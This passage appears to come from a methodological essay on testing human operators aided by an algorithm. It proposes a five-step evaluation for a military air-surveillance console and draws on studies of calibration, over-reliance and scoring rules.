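These are associations, so they don't show that improving someone's calibration would help them use an algorithm. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) describes an experiment that tried to improve calibration. Only the participants who got help calibrating their self-confidence ended up more accurate than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time. But they were already right 78% of the time before seeing the AI's suggestions, so better use of the AI was at most part of the reason.

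Outcome feedback may not be enough to teach calibration. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* cites earlier experiments in which feedback failed to teach it. Operators who receive feedback could therefore learn how much to trust a console but not how much to trust their own judgement.

### A test procedure

For the air-surveillance console, a three-arm test could go as follows:

1. Choose the standard of truth before seeing any results, and make it independent of all three arms. Otherwise the test may reward agreement instead of accuracy. In the radiology experiment, the choice of standard determined whether the algorithm beat most of the radiologists. A navy should also establish the identity of a random sample of aircraft. If it checks only those that triggered an alarm, the hostile aircraft that the algorithm missed never enter the test.

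2. Record what people decide without the algorithm, on the same kinds of cases. Without this record, a test can mistake an error that the person would have made anyway for one that bad advice caused, a problem in the mammogram experiment. Stating a first answer can make people defend it, so the unaided judgements should come from a separate session or from other operators assigned at random. To find out whether weaker operators gain more, analysts should measure ability and improvement on different cases, as Martin did. If they use the same cases, an operator who happened to do badly on them will seem both less able and more improved.

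3. Include enough cases in which the algorithm is wrong, then weight them by how often they occur in use. Too few such cases would hide over-reliance, while too many without weighting would make the people look too useful. Suppose the pair is right in 94% of cases when the algorithm is right and in 48% when it is wrong. If the algorithm is wrong in half the test cases, the pair scores 71% and the algorithm 50%. If it is wrong in only 5% of cases in use, the pair scores 92% and the algorithm 95%. Some of the test should also run at the real error rate, because people may check an aid more carefully when it often fails.

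4. Score the stated probabilities as well as the decisions, using a proper scoring rule. Counting right and wrong decisions can miss a change in calibration, which matters whenever the decision threshold is not 50%. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices judged whether blood cells were cancerous before and after practising with an AI. Those who had seen its cautious probabilities became better calibrated, with the reliability term of their Brier score falling from about 0.06 to 0.04. Two other groups, who had seen more extreme probabilities or only the AI's yes-or-no answers, did not. The share of correct decisions rose by 3 to 4 points in all three groups, so a test of decisions alone would have found no difference between them. The decisions themselves need a score that includes the cost of each kind of error, or the test will treat a missed attack and an unnecessary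 inspection as equally bad.

5. Compute the best achievable combination from the recorded probabilities. An analyst can fit the regression from the previous section to half the cases and test it on the other half. This prevents people from getting the blame when there was little to gain. Suppose operators are right 70% of the time, the algorithm 80%, and the pair 79%. If the formula reaches 84%, as it would with independent errors, the pair wastes useful information, and better training or a different display might help. If it reaches only 80% because the errors are correlated, a better display would gain almost nothing.
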